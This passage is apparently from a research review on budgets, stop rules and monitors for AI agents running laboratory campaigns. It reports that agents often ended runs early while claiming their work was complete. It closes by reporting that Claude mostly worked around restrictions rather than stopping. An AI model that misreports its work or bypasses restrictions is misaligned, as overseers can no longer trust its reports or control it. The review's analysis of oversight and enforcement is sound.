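The proposal came from interviews with 18 experts at ten organizations, who wanted both to work by conversation and to get results they could reproduce. Several organizations said they would check early results by hand and relax their oversight once a system had behaved consistently. Campaign limits could likewise start narrow and widen through amendments. The interviewees may be unusually open to such tools because they came from the customer network of Intellegens, the software company where most of the researchers work.

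Strickland and colleagues also reviewed 20 existing systems and found none that scored at the top for both flexibility and strict execution. Language models assigned the scores and agreed closely with one another, but their agreement does not show that the scores are correct. The full design has not been tested in deployment, and the researchers call such a test their most pressing next step.

The main drawback is that the software can run only the tools and workflows that someone has registered. One materials company in the interviews estimated that about three quarters of its formulation work recombines known components with small variations, which would suit a registry. New research may need a tool that hasn't been registered. A schema can also be too strict. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, wrote a rule to stop decisions that lacked required documents. In its first test on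 invented cases from outside the setting it was designed for, the rule caught every incomplete case but also blocked every complete one.

*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) describes a related approach. The language model only fills in a structured statement of what the user wants, and ordinary code builds the workflow from that statement. A person approves the workflow before the system reserves computers and again before the workflow runs. This leaves the model fewer ways to introduce an error, though it can still misunderstand the request.

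A schema alone would not have caught the budget edit, because 30 is as valid a number of injections as 20. The schema would also have to require a signed amendment for any change to the limit, and the software would have to refuse a record without one. Even a correctly authorized request may be bad science. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) says of its own system that schema checks establish that a workflow has the declared form, but not that its evidence answers the research question.

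### ControlA and errors inside the limits

Suppose a detector drifts halfway through an approved campaign. Every later injection still uses a permitted well and the right method, so nothing in the card or a schema would stop the run, and the agent may plan its next measurements from bad data. *ControlA* (Gueroudji, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors that spread silently like this. Its framework combines monitoring of the whole workflow with safeguards on each agent, in order to detect errors early, contain them and recover. Both are linked to a provenance record, which traces every result back to the data and steps that produced it. In the drift example, the software would use this record to find and set aside every result that depended on the faulty detector, while the rest of the campaign continued.

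ControlA is a conceptual framework, so it has no measured failure rates to compare with the oxidant screen. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) provides a working version of the recording layer as open-source software that captures agents' actions in near real time.

In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) put deliberate faults into two scientific workflows and tested different controls on 60 cases. Containing failures and recovering from them increased the number of correct results. But workflows with fixed rules and no extra validation still released 37 invalid results, while those that validated every candidate result released none. Adding a language model to choose corrections and review releases made no measurable difference. The faults were artificial and occurred in calculations, but the results suggest that a laboratory needs to test its results directly, for example by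 measuring a known standard at intervals, before a provenance record can help it contain failures.

The same record helps identify which work must be redone after an amendment. In a small synthetic test by Salas, a policy changed partway through a job, and tracing which tasks depended on the old policy reduced the number to redo from 18 to three. For the oxidant screen, a larger injection budget would leave every earlier measurement valid, but a new instrument method would not, so the preview of that amendment should include the cost of measuring the affected wells again.

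## Setting a budget and a rule for stopping

The card for the oxidant screen set a budget of 20 injections and let the agent decide whether to stop sooner. A hard budget gives the agent no reason to stop while money remains. A stop rule can provide one by comparing the value of the next experiment with its cost. The budget is still necessary because a stop rule relies on predictions that may be wrong.

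### Enforcing a hard budget

*RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing agents that do AI research, enforces the budget outside the agent. Each paid service checks the remaining balance before it starts a job and records the cost when the job ends. Once the money is gone, the services reject further paid work and stop any training run in progress. The agent can look up its balance at any time to plan its spending.

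A balance check alone can fail when jobs overlap. If $100 remains, two $60 jobs that start together could both pass. The software can prevent this by setting aside each job's maximum cost at the start and returning what the job doesn't use. It also has to account for jobs that run on several processors at once. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), where agents planned and ran the training of a model that writes database queries, the software divided the remaining processor time by the number of graphics processors (GPUs) in use. With 3,600 GPU-seconds left, four GPUs could run for 15 minutes.

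The budget should also reserve enough to finish the work properly. In that study, one agent's plan reserved 1,800 GPU-seconds for saving and cleanup, and at least 3,000 for producing the final results. A laboratory could likewise reserve enough time and material to flush a reactor and remeasure its best recipe.

*CADAQUES* (2026), software for cost-aware experiment selection, charges the cost of deciding what to run to the same budget as the experiment itself. The budget has a separate balance for each resource, such as money and time. The released version has no language-model planner, so it doesn't measure how much including the cost of decisions matters for agents. Including it clearly mattered on the flow reactor, where the model cost more than the chemistry.

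### Four common stop rules

| Rule | When the campaign stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | After 30 runs, for example | Ignores the results |
| No improvement for k runs | The best result has not changed in the last k runs | Bad luck can trigger it |
| Bound on remaining regret | The best possible result is very probably within a chosen tolerance | Ignores the cost of getting that close |
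| Expected improvement below cost | No remaining candidate is worth its price | Needs a trustworthy surrogate model and a price for improvement |

A fixed number of runs is easy to approve and enforce. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) object in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* that a fixed budget gives no assurance about the quality of the result and can waste expensive experiments. A campaign with a budget of 30 runs that finds an excellent recipe on the fifth will still make the other 25.

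A rule that stops after k runs without improvement uses the results, but only crudely. Suppose each new run has a 20% chance of beating the best so far. Five runs in a row will all fail to do so 33% of the time, so a rule with k = 5 may well end a campaign that still has good prospects. Raising k to 10 lowers that chance to 11%, but then every campaign the rule stops will have ended with ten runs that brought no improvement.

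In the third rule, regret is the gap between a result and the best one possible. The rule is used with an acquisition function that picks the candidate with the highest plausible result, meaning its predicted result plus a multiple m of its uncertainty, s. No other candidate has a higher plausible result, and the chosen candidate should do no worse than its prediction minus m × s, so its regret is at most about 2 × m × s. If m is 3 and s is 2 points of yield, the bound is 12 points. To guarantee a result within one point of the best, s would have to fall below a sixth of a point.

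In the standard theory, m also grows with the number of variables and experiments, which makes the bound looser. Wang and colleagues derive a tighter bound that allows for noisy measurements. If the surrogate model's assumptions hold, their rule stops with a result within the tolerance, with a chosen probability. The rule suits a laboratory that must show that its result is close to the best possible, but it doesn't help a chemist decide whether the last percentage point of yield is worth another $5,000.

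### Comparing the next run with its price

To use the fourth rule, the chemist has to state what an improvement is worth. Suppose her best yield is 80%, each further point is worth $500 to the laboratory, and a run costs $300. The surrogate model predicts that the most promising candidate will yield 78%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the prediction follows a normal distribution, its expected improvement is

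s × [φ(z) + z × Φ(z)], with z = (predicted result − best result) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. With z at −0.5, φ(z) is 0.352 and Φ(z) is 0.309. The expected improvement is 4 × (0.352 − 0.154), or about 0.79 points, which is worth $396. That is more than $300, so the campaign should continue, even though the candidate has only a 31% chance of beating the current best of 80%. When it does, it beats it by 2.6 points on average.

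If the standard deviation is 2 points instead, the candidate's chance of beating 80% falls to 16%, and its average margin when it does falls to about one point. The expected improvement is about 0.17 points, worth $83. If no other candidate is worth its price, the campaign should stop.

The decision changes at a standard deviation of just under 3.5 points, so an overconfident surrogate model can end a campaign too early. The cost of a run also has to include every expense. If choosing and analysing each run adds $100 in model fees, the total is $400, and the candidate valued at $396 is no longer worth running. Money already spent doesn't enter the calculation, because stopping won't recover it.

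A laboratory that pays by the plate rather than by the recipe, as in the GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign, should compare the price of a plate with the improvement expected from the whole plate. That improvement is less than the sum of the improvements expected from each recipe alone, because only the best result counts.

### Where the rule comes from

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule from the Pandora's box problem. A player faces several closed boxes, each with a known price to open and an unknown prize. The player may open boxes in any order and stop at any time, but keeps only the best prize found.

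Suppose a box costs $10 to open and is equally likely to contain $100 or nothing. A player who already holds a prize worth g dollars has a 50% chance of gaining 100 − g dollars by opening it. Opening the box breaks even when ½ × (100 − g) = 10, so its break-even value is g = $80, which summarizes the box in a single number. A player holding less than $80 should open the box, and one holding more should leave it closed.

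In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to open boxes in order of their break-even values, highest first, and to stop once the best prize found so far is at least as high as the break-even value of every unopened box. The proof assumes that the boxes are independent, meaning that opening one reveals nothing about the others.

An untested recipe resembles a closed box. Its break-even value is the yield g at which

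expected improvement over g = cost of the run

At $500 a point, a $300 run costs the equivalent of 0.6 points. The chemist's candidate has a break-even value of about 80.7% when its standard deviation is 4, and about 78.4% when it is 2. Her best yield so far is 80%, so under Weitzman's strategy she would run the candidate in the first case but not in the second, as before. The two calculations always agree because expected improvement shrinks as the yield to beat rises. Once the best result reaches a candidate's break-even value, the candidate's expected improvement can't exceed its cost.

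Recipes aren't independent, however. A good result at 80 °C raises the prediction for 85 °C. Xie and colleagues therefore refit the surrogate model and recalculate every break-even value after each result. Weitzman's proof that the strategy is the best possible doesn't cover related recipes, but Xie and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that their rule does no worse on average than stopping after the first experiment, counting both the remaining regret and the money spent.

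The guarantee holds because the rule allows another experiment only while some candidate's expected improvement is at least its cost, and the acquisition function must then choose such a candidate. Over the whole campaign, the average cost of the later experiments therefore can't exceed the average improvement they bring. No stronger guarantee is possible in general, because when experiments are expensive enough, the best choice is to stop after the first one.

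The choice of acquisition function therefore matters, and Xie and colleagues use either the break-even value or expected improvement divided by cost. The guarantee also assumes the surrogate model's probabilities are correct. It applies only on average over many campaigns, so a single campaign can still lose money.

A laboratory that can't put a dollar value on a point of yield can derive one from its budget. Xie and colleagues show that average spending will stay within a budget B if each dollar counts as U / (B − C) points, where C is the cost of the first experiment and U is the expected gap between its result and the best possible one. Suppose the chemist has $6,300, her first run costs $300, and she expects it to fall 30 points short of the best possible yield. Each dollar then counts as 30 / 6,000, or 0.005 points, so a point is worth $200.

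At that price, the candidate with a standard deviation of 4 is worth only $158, so the rule stops the campaign. Because the formula can stop a campaign too early and leave money unspent, Xie and colleagues also describe a version that halves the weight on cost each time the rule would stop. One halving raises the value of a point to $400 and the candidate's value to $316, so the campaign would resume. The formula limits only average spending, so the laboratory still needs a hard budget for each campaign.

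### How the rule performed

Xie and colleagues tested the rule on artificial functions and on recorded results from tuning neural networks, not in a laboratory. They scored each rule by adding the remaining regret to the cost of the search, so a lower score was better. On artificial functions with eight variables, their rule came close to the best stopping time in hindsight.

The tuning records covered 35 datasets, with 2,000 possible configurations for each. Compared with six other rules, the proposed rule came first on 7 to 14 datasets and finished in the top three on 21 to 28, depending on the acquisition function and the weight given to cost. A rule ranked at random would finish in the top three on 15, on average. In a separate benchmark on the size of neural networks, two simple rules based on recent improvement scored better than the proposed rule on two of three datasets. One of them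 stopped after five runs without a new best result.

On six datasets, the new rule stopped within the 200-run limit in 584 of 600 trials when paired with either of its intended acquisition functions. In the same trials, a rule that waits for the gap between upper and lower confidence bounds to narrow reached the limit 585 times. But when Xie and colleagues paired their own rule with an acquisition function that ignores cost, it never stopped early in 300 trials, so a laboratory can't simply add the rule to whatever optimizer it already has.

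The guarantee can also fail when the surrogate model is wrong. In a test where the software had to predict the cost of each run, the rule did worse on one dataset than stopping immediately. It also tended to do badly when the score it optimized poorly predicted the score that mattered. On the 14 datasets where one version of the rule finished outside the top three, only 36% of the 20 best configurations by the first score were also among the 20 best by the second, compared with 84% on the other 21 datasets. A laboratory has the same problem if it optimizes a reaction in tiny wells but needs it to work in a flask.

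A surrogate model's early predictions are unstable, so Xie and colleagues did not let any rule stop a search during its first 20 evaluations. This waiting period is the main obstacle to using stopping rules in small campaigns. A laboratory with material for 25 experiments would use most of it before a rule could stop the search. Shortening the wait would risk stopping on the basis of a poorly fitted model, so the software should pause so that a person can check the model before the campaign ends.

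### Noisy measurements

The basic version of the rule assumes exact measurements. Xie and colleagues fixed the noise in their surrogate models at almost zero and left noisy measurements for later work. Noise can make the rule stop too early or too late.

The rule stops too early when the best result was partly luck. Suppose the recipe that measured 80% really yields 78%. The candidate with a standard deviation of 2 is worth $83 when compared with 80%, so the campaign stops, but it is worth $399 when compared with 78%, so the campaign should continue. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes an alternative baseline, the highest average prediction among the settings already tested. This reduces the effect of a single lucky measurement, and the paper's analysis of stopping by expected improvement holds for either baseline.

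The rule stops too late when its standard deviation includes measurement noise. If the surrogate model predicts with no uncertainty that a recipe's true yield is 78%, but repeat measurements vary by 4 points, another run cannot reveal a better recipe. A calculation that uses those 4 points would still value the run at $396 every round. The standard deviation in the formula should therefore describe only uncertainty about the true yield.

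The rule also leaves out repeat tests, because it covers only settings that the laboratory has not tested. When measurements are noisy, retesting the setting that looks best so far may be the best use of the next $300.

### Runs paid for in instalments

Some runs can pause and resume. A long simulation can save its state, and a laboratory can measure a cell culture every day and discard it early. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to each instalment of a run. The software continues with the candidate whose next instalment has the highest expected improvement, and stops when no instalment is worth its cost. This also does no worse on average than stopping immediately, if the surrogate model is right.

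However, the rule is based only on the next step, so it can miss the value of information. Suppose the next $300 instalment can't beat the best result so far, but has a 50% chance of showing that another $300 instalment would add 5 points, worth $2,500. Under the rule, work stops because the next instalment has an expected improvement of zero. Yet paying for it is worth −$300 + ½ × ($2,500 − $300) = $800 on average.

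Vu and colleagues wrote a correction that looks two steps ahead whenever the simple rule would stop. When instalments were cheap, the correction helped on two of three sets of recorded training runs. When they were expensive, the simple rule was mostly about as good. If that holds outside software, a laboratory with costly experiments loses little by using the simple rule, which looks only one step ahead.

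Considering cost may help less when choosing an experiment than when deciding whether to stop. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) describes an optimizer that can stop a sample partway through a series of processing and measurement stages. Dividing each option's value by its cost generally gave worse results than treating all stages as equally expensive, because it favoured short-term savings. A laboratory that ignores cost when choosing an experiment should still check that the experiment is worth its cost before running it, because Xie and colleagues' guarantee depends on this check.

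### How the budget affected one agent's search

A hard budget can also change how an agent searches. Liu and colleagues replayed the oxidant screen on a simulated instrument, which returned the stored measurement for each well the agent chose. They ran 23 campaigns at nine budgets ranging from one to 28 injections, with one campaign each at 20 and 28 injections and three at each of the others. A campaign succeeded if the agent named the best well, which contained the highest dose of potassium permanganate.

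| Budget (injections) | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance that a random selection includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 28 | 8 of 8 | 57% to 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with 14.5 on average for a random order. With 12 or more injections, it also ranked all six oxidant systems correctly. The extra injections therefore helped the agent rank the other oxidants but did not improve its choice of the best well.

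In the campaign with 28 injections, the agent had enough to measure every well, so it instead worked through the plate in sequence and did not reach the best well until its 21st injection. It had been instructed to minimize injections and to skip wells whose outcome it already knew. Liu and colleagues conclude that a person should choose the budget deliberately and state whether the aim is to find the best condition quickly or to describe the whole plate. Only one campaign used this budget, so the change in behaviour could be due to chance.

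Liu and colleagues compared the language model only with random selection, so these results don't show that it is a good way to choose wells. They note that fixed schedules, simple heuristics and Bayesian optimization could also exploit the plate's layout. For example, a schedule that measured the highest dose of each oxidant first would have reached the best well within six injections without a model, while one that started with the lowest doses would have needed up to 24. A fair test would give several methods the same budgets and the same plates, including some on which the highest dose is not the best.

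The replay also does not show that eight injections is a suitable budget for other plates, since nobody knows in advance how many a new plate will need. A laboratory could instead set the hard budget somewhat above its best guess and use a stop rule to end the campaign sooner.

### Releasing money in stages

A single approval for a large computation can commit a lot of money to a script that has never run. *CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries each experiment at a small scale first. CodeScientist generates research ideas about AI agents, then writes and debugs code to test them. Its instructions define three sizes of experiment. A mini-pilot takes a few minutes and might use ten questions. A pilot takes up to an hour or two and might use a few hundred. The full experiment uses all the data.

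According to the paper's main text, the system moves automatically from a successful pilot to the full experiment. However, the planning instructions in the appendix require the system to stop after the pilot so that a person can check the results and switch it to full scale. Stopping is safer when the full run is expensive, because the person can see the pilot's results before deciding whether to continue.

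Every experiment also had hard limits. The table shows them with the average use over 250 experiments.

| Resource | Limit | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $10 | $4.23 |
| Total time | 6 hours | 131 minutes |
| Rounds of debugging | 25 | 15.8 |
| Model fees in one round | $1 | Not reported |
| Running time in one round | 90 minutes | Not reported |

Only 41% of the experiments finished successfully. Another 32% reached the limit on debugging rounds, 18% ran out of time, and 9% failed because the code was too long for the model to write. None reached the $10 limit, so a cap on money alone would have let failing experiments continue after the limits on time and debugging rounds had stopped them. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long surpassed, so failures may be much rarer now. A limit on attempts is still useful, because an agent stuck on a fault can keep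 retrying for a long time while spending little money.

The value of a pilot depends on how likely a fault is. Suppose a $500 pilot catches 80% of the faults that would waste a $6,000 computation. If the chance of such a fault is 30%, the pilot saves $1,440 on average (0.3 × 0.8 × $6,000), for a net gain of $940. If the chance is below about 10%, the pilot costs more than it saves, unless its results are also useful in the main campaign.

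The table shows how a laboratory might release $10,000 for an invented simulation campaign.

| Stage | Limit | Condition for releasing the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test run | $20 and 10 minutes | The script finishes and reproduces a known result |
| Pilot | $500 and one day | A person has checked the results, and the measured cost per run is close to the forecast |
| Main campaign | $6,000, with a stop rule | The stop rule has ended the search, or the money has run out |
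| Reserve | $3,480 | A person approves each use, such as confirming the best result |

The amounts for each stage need checking too. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, the agent that had planned its own budget allowed 900 GPU-seconds for a pilot but also required a reserve of 1,800 for saving the results. The pilot couldn't fit within this limit, so an amendment raised it to 2,700. Software could have caught the error by adding up the amounts in the plan before anyone approved it.

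That pilot used only 284 GPU-seconds for eight training steps, or about 35 per step including start-up. A measurement like this is a better basis for setting the main run's budget than the original limit. A rule based on training progress stopped the main run after 500 steps, with budget still left.

Pilots are more useful for finding broken code than for judging whether an idea works. Jansen and colleagues warn that their small, cheap experiments produced false positives and probably missed all but the largest effects. Three of CodeScientist's 19 candidate discoveries failed to replicate when a researcher reran the experiments with more samples. A disappointing pilot is therefore a weak reason to abandon an idea, unless the pilot was large enough to detect an improvement worth paying for.

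## Whether agents stop at the right time on their own

A stop rule based on expected improvement needs a surrogate model and a value for each unit of improvement. Many campaigns have neither, for instance when an agent is debugging a simulation or looking for the cause of a failed reaction. The person in charge could instead tell the agent to stop when further work is no longer worthwhile. Researchers have tested agents' stopping decisions mostly on coding and information tasks, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. Some agents quit with most of their budget left, and others continued even though their own assessments gave them no reason to.

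### Quitting after handing in work

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of long tasks in which software scores each version of the work an agent submits and keeps the best one. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a model, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, produced 665 usable runs. The agents themselves ended 65.6% of these runs, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. FrontierSWE has 34 software-engineering tasks with a limit of 20 hours. Of 1,517 runs by nine models, 77.4% ended early, at a median of 53% of the limit, but the records don't give the reason.

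Agents tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it was an improvement. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best score only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for other submissions in the same runs. In their closing messages, agents claimed that the work was complete in 87% of the runs they ended themselves and mentioned the time in only 3%.

To check whether agents that stopped early could have improved their scores, Zheng and colleagues looked for other runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point and were still going. By the deadline, those runs had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

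How long a model kept working also had little to do with how productively it worked. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically used 21% of their allotted time, while GLM-5.2 used all of it. The two models that stopped early gained the most per hour of work but had the smallest gains overall.

Zheng and colleagues then used the recorded runs to work out how other rules would have performed. Starting a fresh run whenever the agent quit, and keeping the best result, would have added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE within the same time limit. When the rule also restarted any run that had gone 20% of the time limit without improving, scores fell by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE.

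That second result counts against the common rule of stopping after k attempts without improvement. A long spell without improvement made the next one less likely to come soon, but did not make it smaller. Its size depended on headroom, the gap between a run's best score and the level that other runs reached on the same task. For example, two runs by one model on an AutoLab task had each gone about 10% of the time limit without a new best, so a rule that only counts failures would treat them alike. But the run with 65 points went on to gain 22.7, and the one with 91 points gained 1.0.

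A laboratory with records of similar reactions could make the same comparison. If an agent says it is finished at a 60% yield and similar reactions usually reach 80%, the software should refer the decision to a person. Restarting is a worse option in a laboratory than in coding because it uses up new material. Telling the agent to continue from its existing data would use less material, but there is little evidence about how well that works. Zheng and colleagues could not test this approach on recorded runs, and they cite only three selected runs from another benchmark, in which it raised scores by 7 to 25%.

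### Continuing after useless results

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mistake. Their agents had eight actions to answer a question by searching ten paragraphs. In some trials, the researchers replaced every search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question to simulate a broken search tool. After each result, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful, so that the question could not influence the agent.

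The seven agents were mostly small open models, but included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models whose judgements the researchers recorded labelled the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

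When the agents were told their budget, they stopped at different times but still did not respond to the evidence. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models' answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made about twice as many searches with the broken tool and were no more successful.

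Writing the stopping rule into the instructions worked only partly at best. Enforcing it in software worked much better. After an agent judged five results in a row useless, the software removed every option except answering. This raised every model's success with the broken tool, and doubling the budget did not change the stopping point. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that partly followed the evidence without help, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its success with the broken tool from 40% to 51%.

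A laboratory agent could make the same mistake with a blocked instrument, describing each measurement as unusable and then requesting another. The flow reactor's limit of five failed experiments in a row guards against this even if the agent doesn't act on its own conclusions. The software may not need the agent to judge the results either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a simple program that counted the words a result shared with the question detected useless results about as well as the agents did. Laboratory software could similarly check whether a signal rises above the background.

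However, the right limit on failures depends on the equipment. In these tests, tools that recovered did so after at most three bad results. If an instrument often needs six runs to settle, a limit of five would stop it before it became useful.

Different tasks may explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. An AutoLab agent has something to submit once it has a working version, but a searching agent has to find an answer first. In both studies, a submission or a deadline predicted when an agent would stop better than the value of more work did.

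### Asking the agent whether it will fail

An agent that doesn't stop at the right time might still give a useful warning. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information in multiple steps, fixing real software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse business. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed each one to the model that had produced it. At each step, they asked the model how much more of the budget the task would need or whether success had become impossible.

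The models' warnings of failure came late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. On all four kinds of task, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it.

Although the warnings came late, software that ended each run at the first prediction of failure would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. (Tokens are the pieces of text by which companies measure and bill model use.) It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

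The savings behind these averages varied widely between tasks. They were 42 to 91% in the warehouse task, where the researchers had designed half the cases to be impossible, but 7 to 51% on software bugs and close to zero for most models on information searches. The warehouse task also produced 545 of the 562 wrong warnings, which would have ended runs that were on course to succeed. It was the only task in which agents committed money, time and storage space as well as tokens, so it is the closest of the four to a laboratory campaign.

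Ordinary software can make part of this forecast. In the warehouse, assuming that spending would continue at its average rate often predicted the total cost about as well as the models did. A laboratory could show that projection next to the agent's estimate at no extra cost.

### Separate monitors and false aborts

A false abort ends a run that would have succeeded. The risk can grow with the number of checks because a good run must pass every one. Suppose each check wrongly flags 2% of good runs. Ten checks would stop 2% of good runs if they all flagged the same ones, 20% if each flagged different ones, and about 18% if their errors were independent. Lin and colleagues report false-abort rates of 2.2 to 6.6%, but these are shares of individual predictions, so they don't directly measure how many good runs a laboratory would lose.

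In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed an early-abort cascade, a series of six checks that can stop a run before it finishes. The user chooses what share of successful runs must survive all six checks, and the software divides the permitted losses among the checks. Each check reads the model's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. The researchers tested the cascade on three small open models in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop.

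The cascade saved 25 to 60% of the tokens the models generated when its target was to keep 90% of successful runs, and 7 to 32% when the target was 97%. On average, it came close to its targets. It needs access to a model's activations, so laboratories can't use it with closed commercial models.

Showing that a monitor rarely stops successful runs also takes more data than most laboratories have. If a monitor stops none of n successful test runs, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it would let at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of successful runs continue. Guaranteeing 99% at that confidence therefore takes 299 successful test runs. A laboratory with records of only 12 successful campaigns could guarantee no more than 78%, even if its monitor stopped none of them.

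*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads only the visible record, so it also works with closed models. The researchers trained small language models on records of 4,867 coding tasks with known outcomes. At the agent's fifth step and every third step after that, the monitor reads the last three actions and their results and estimates the chance of failure. The researchers set its threshold to stop no more than 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set. They then replayed recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the more expensive SWE-bench Pro.

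| Benchmark and agent | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8% | 8.4% | −30.6% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the same threshold stopped 1% of successful runs on one benchmark and almost 28% on the other. Runs on Pro were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to make a mistake. A laboratory that moved a monitor from one type of reaction to another could have the same problem. It should first have the monitor flag runs without stopping them, and count how many of the flagged runs succeed.

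The savings from StopLoss and the cascade aren't comparable, because the tasks, agents and measures all differ. Ruan and colleagues compared monitoring internal activations with monitoring visible behaviour inside their own system. Where the gap was largest, monitoring activations saved 42% of tokens and monitoring behaviour saved 10%. But their behavioural monitor used a few simple measures, such as the number of error messages, and did not read the record as StopLoss does.

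### When a monitor pays for itself

Liang and colleagues give a condition for a monitor to lower the cost of each success:

g > m + r

Here g is the share of the original spending that the monitor avoids, m is the monitor's own cost as a share of that spending, and r is the share of successful runs it wrongly stops. The monitor multiplies total spending by 1 − g + m and the number of successes by 1 − r, so the cost per success falls only if 1 − g + m is less than 1 − r.

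An accurate monitor can still cost more than it saves. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Verified tasks, it stopped 32% of failing runs and only 4.3% of successful ones. This avoided 16.0% of what the agent would have spent without a monitor, but the monitor itself cost 44.9% of that amount, so each success cost 34.7% more.

Monitoring fees matter less when the experiments are expensive, but false aborts still matter. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 campaigns at $5,000 each and ten succeed, so each success costs $10,000. A monitor avoids $15,000 of spending, costs $1,000 and wrongly ends one campaign that would have succeeded. Then g is 15%, m is 1% and r is 10%, so the monitor passes. The nine remaining successes cost $86,000, or about $9,560 each.

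That calculation assumes the laboratory can replace the lost success at the usual price. If a success is worth $50,000 and the laboratory can't repeat the campaign, it has saved $14,000 by using the monitor and lost $50,000. It is then better to respond to a warning by pausing the campaign and asking a person. Reviewing five flagged campaigns at $200 each costs $1,000, and the laboratory keeps the good campaign if the reviewer recognizes it and the samples survive the wait.

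### Spending in simulated biology

*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task closer to biology. The agents had to work out which proteins caused heart disease in 20 artificial populations of 54,000 people, using genetic data, protein levels and health records. They could also buy simulated experiments. Perturbing a protein in cells cost $150,000, and knocking it down in a living organism cost $400,000. Nine models worked on each population once with each of three budgets ($0, $450,000 and $2 million), for a total of 540 runs.

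The two best agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, spent 93% and 95% of the $2 million budget. Their average scores were 0.13 and 0.07 points out of 100 higher than when they had no money for experiments. They found roughly 60 to 65% of the true causes, about the same share as without the money. Unspent money did not count toward the score, so the agents had no reason to save it. Even so, spending most of a budget may yield very little new information.

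Part of the problem was the agents' choice of experiments. In 15 populations, one true cause was a protein that acted mainly over several years, and a harmless protein looked much like it. A knockdown experiment could have told the two apart, but no agent tested either protein in any of these pairs. LabBench found a similar weakness in how agents choose the next experiment.

Some agents also stopped before their results arrived. In 16 of the 143 runs that received at least one experiment, the agent had ordered it in the same turn as its final answer. This happened partly because the software ended the run at the first valid answer, even though the instructions invited agents to revise a provisional one. A laboratory can prevent this by keeping a campaign open while a measurement is pending.

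Other simulations also found that agents can spend a budget badly without stopping too early or too late. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), a budget 125 times larger raised the share of problems an agent solved exactly from 17% to 78%. But the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of its attempts at the largest budget, and in none at smaller ones. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements in a simulated search for good candidates. Three models spent most of their measurements retesting candidates, largely because they ran short of new ones to try. A list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, so an agent that keeps repeating itself may need new options more than it needs to be stopped.

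### Which halts to leave to the agent

An agent can safely decide to pause a run when the equipment and samples can wait, because a mistaken pause usually only delays the work. It can also end a simulation or an analysis that someone can resume later. The software should save the state and keep the best result, since the agent's last attempt may not be its best.

A person should confirm any stop that the laboratory can't undo, such as discarding a cell culture or giving up scarce instrument time. The agent's claim that the work is complete is weak evidence for such a decision. The person should also see the best result so far, what similar campaigns achieved and how much budget is left. A monitor's warning is a good reason to ask for this review, but the monitor should not end an expensive campaign automatically unless the laboratory has a record of how often it stops runs that should have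 continued.

Limits on continuing a run, including the hard budget and the maximum number of failed measurements in a row, need enforcement from outside the agent. The agent can label each measurement as usable or not, while the software counts the labels and halts the run. The agent must not be able to change the count or the limit. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

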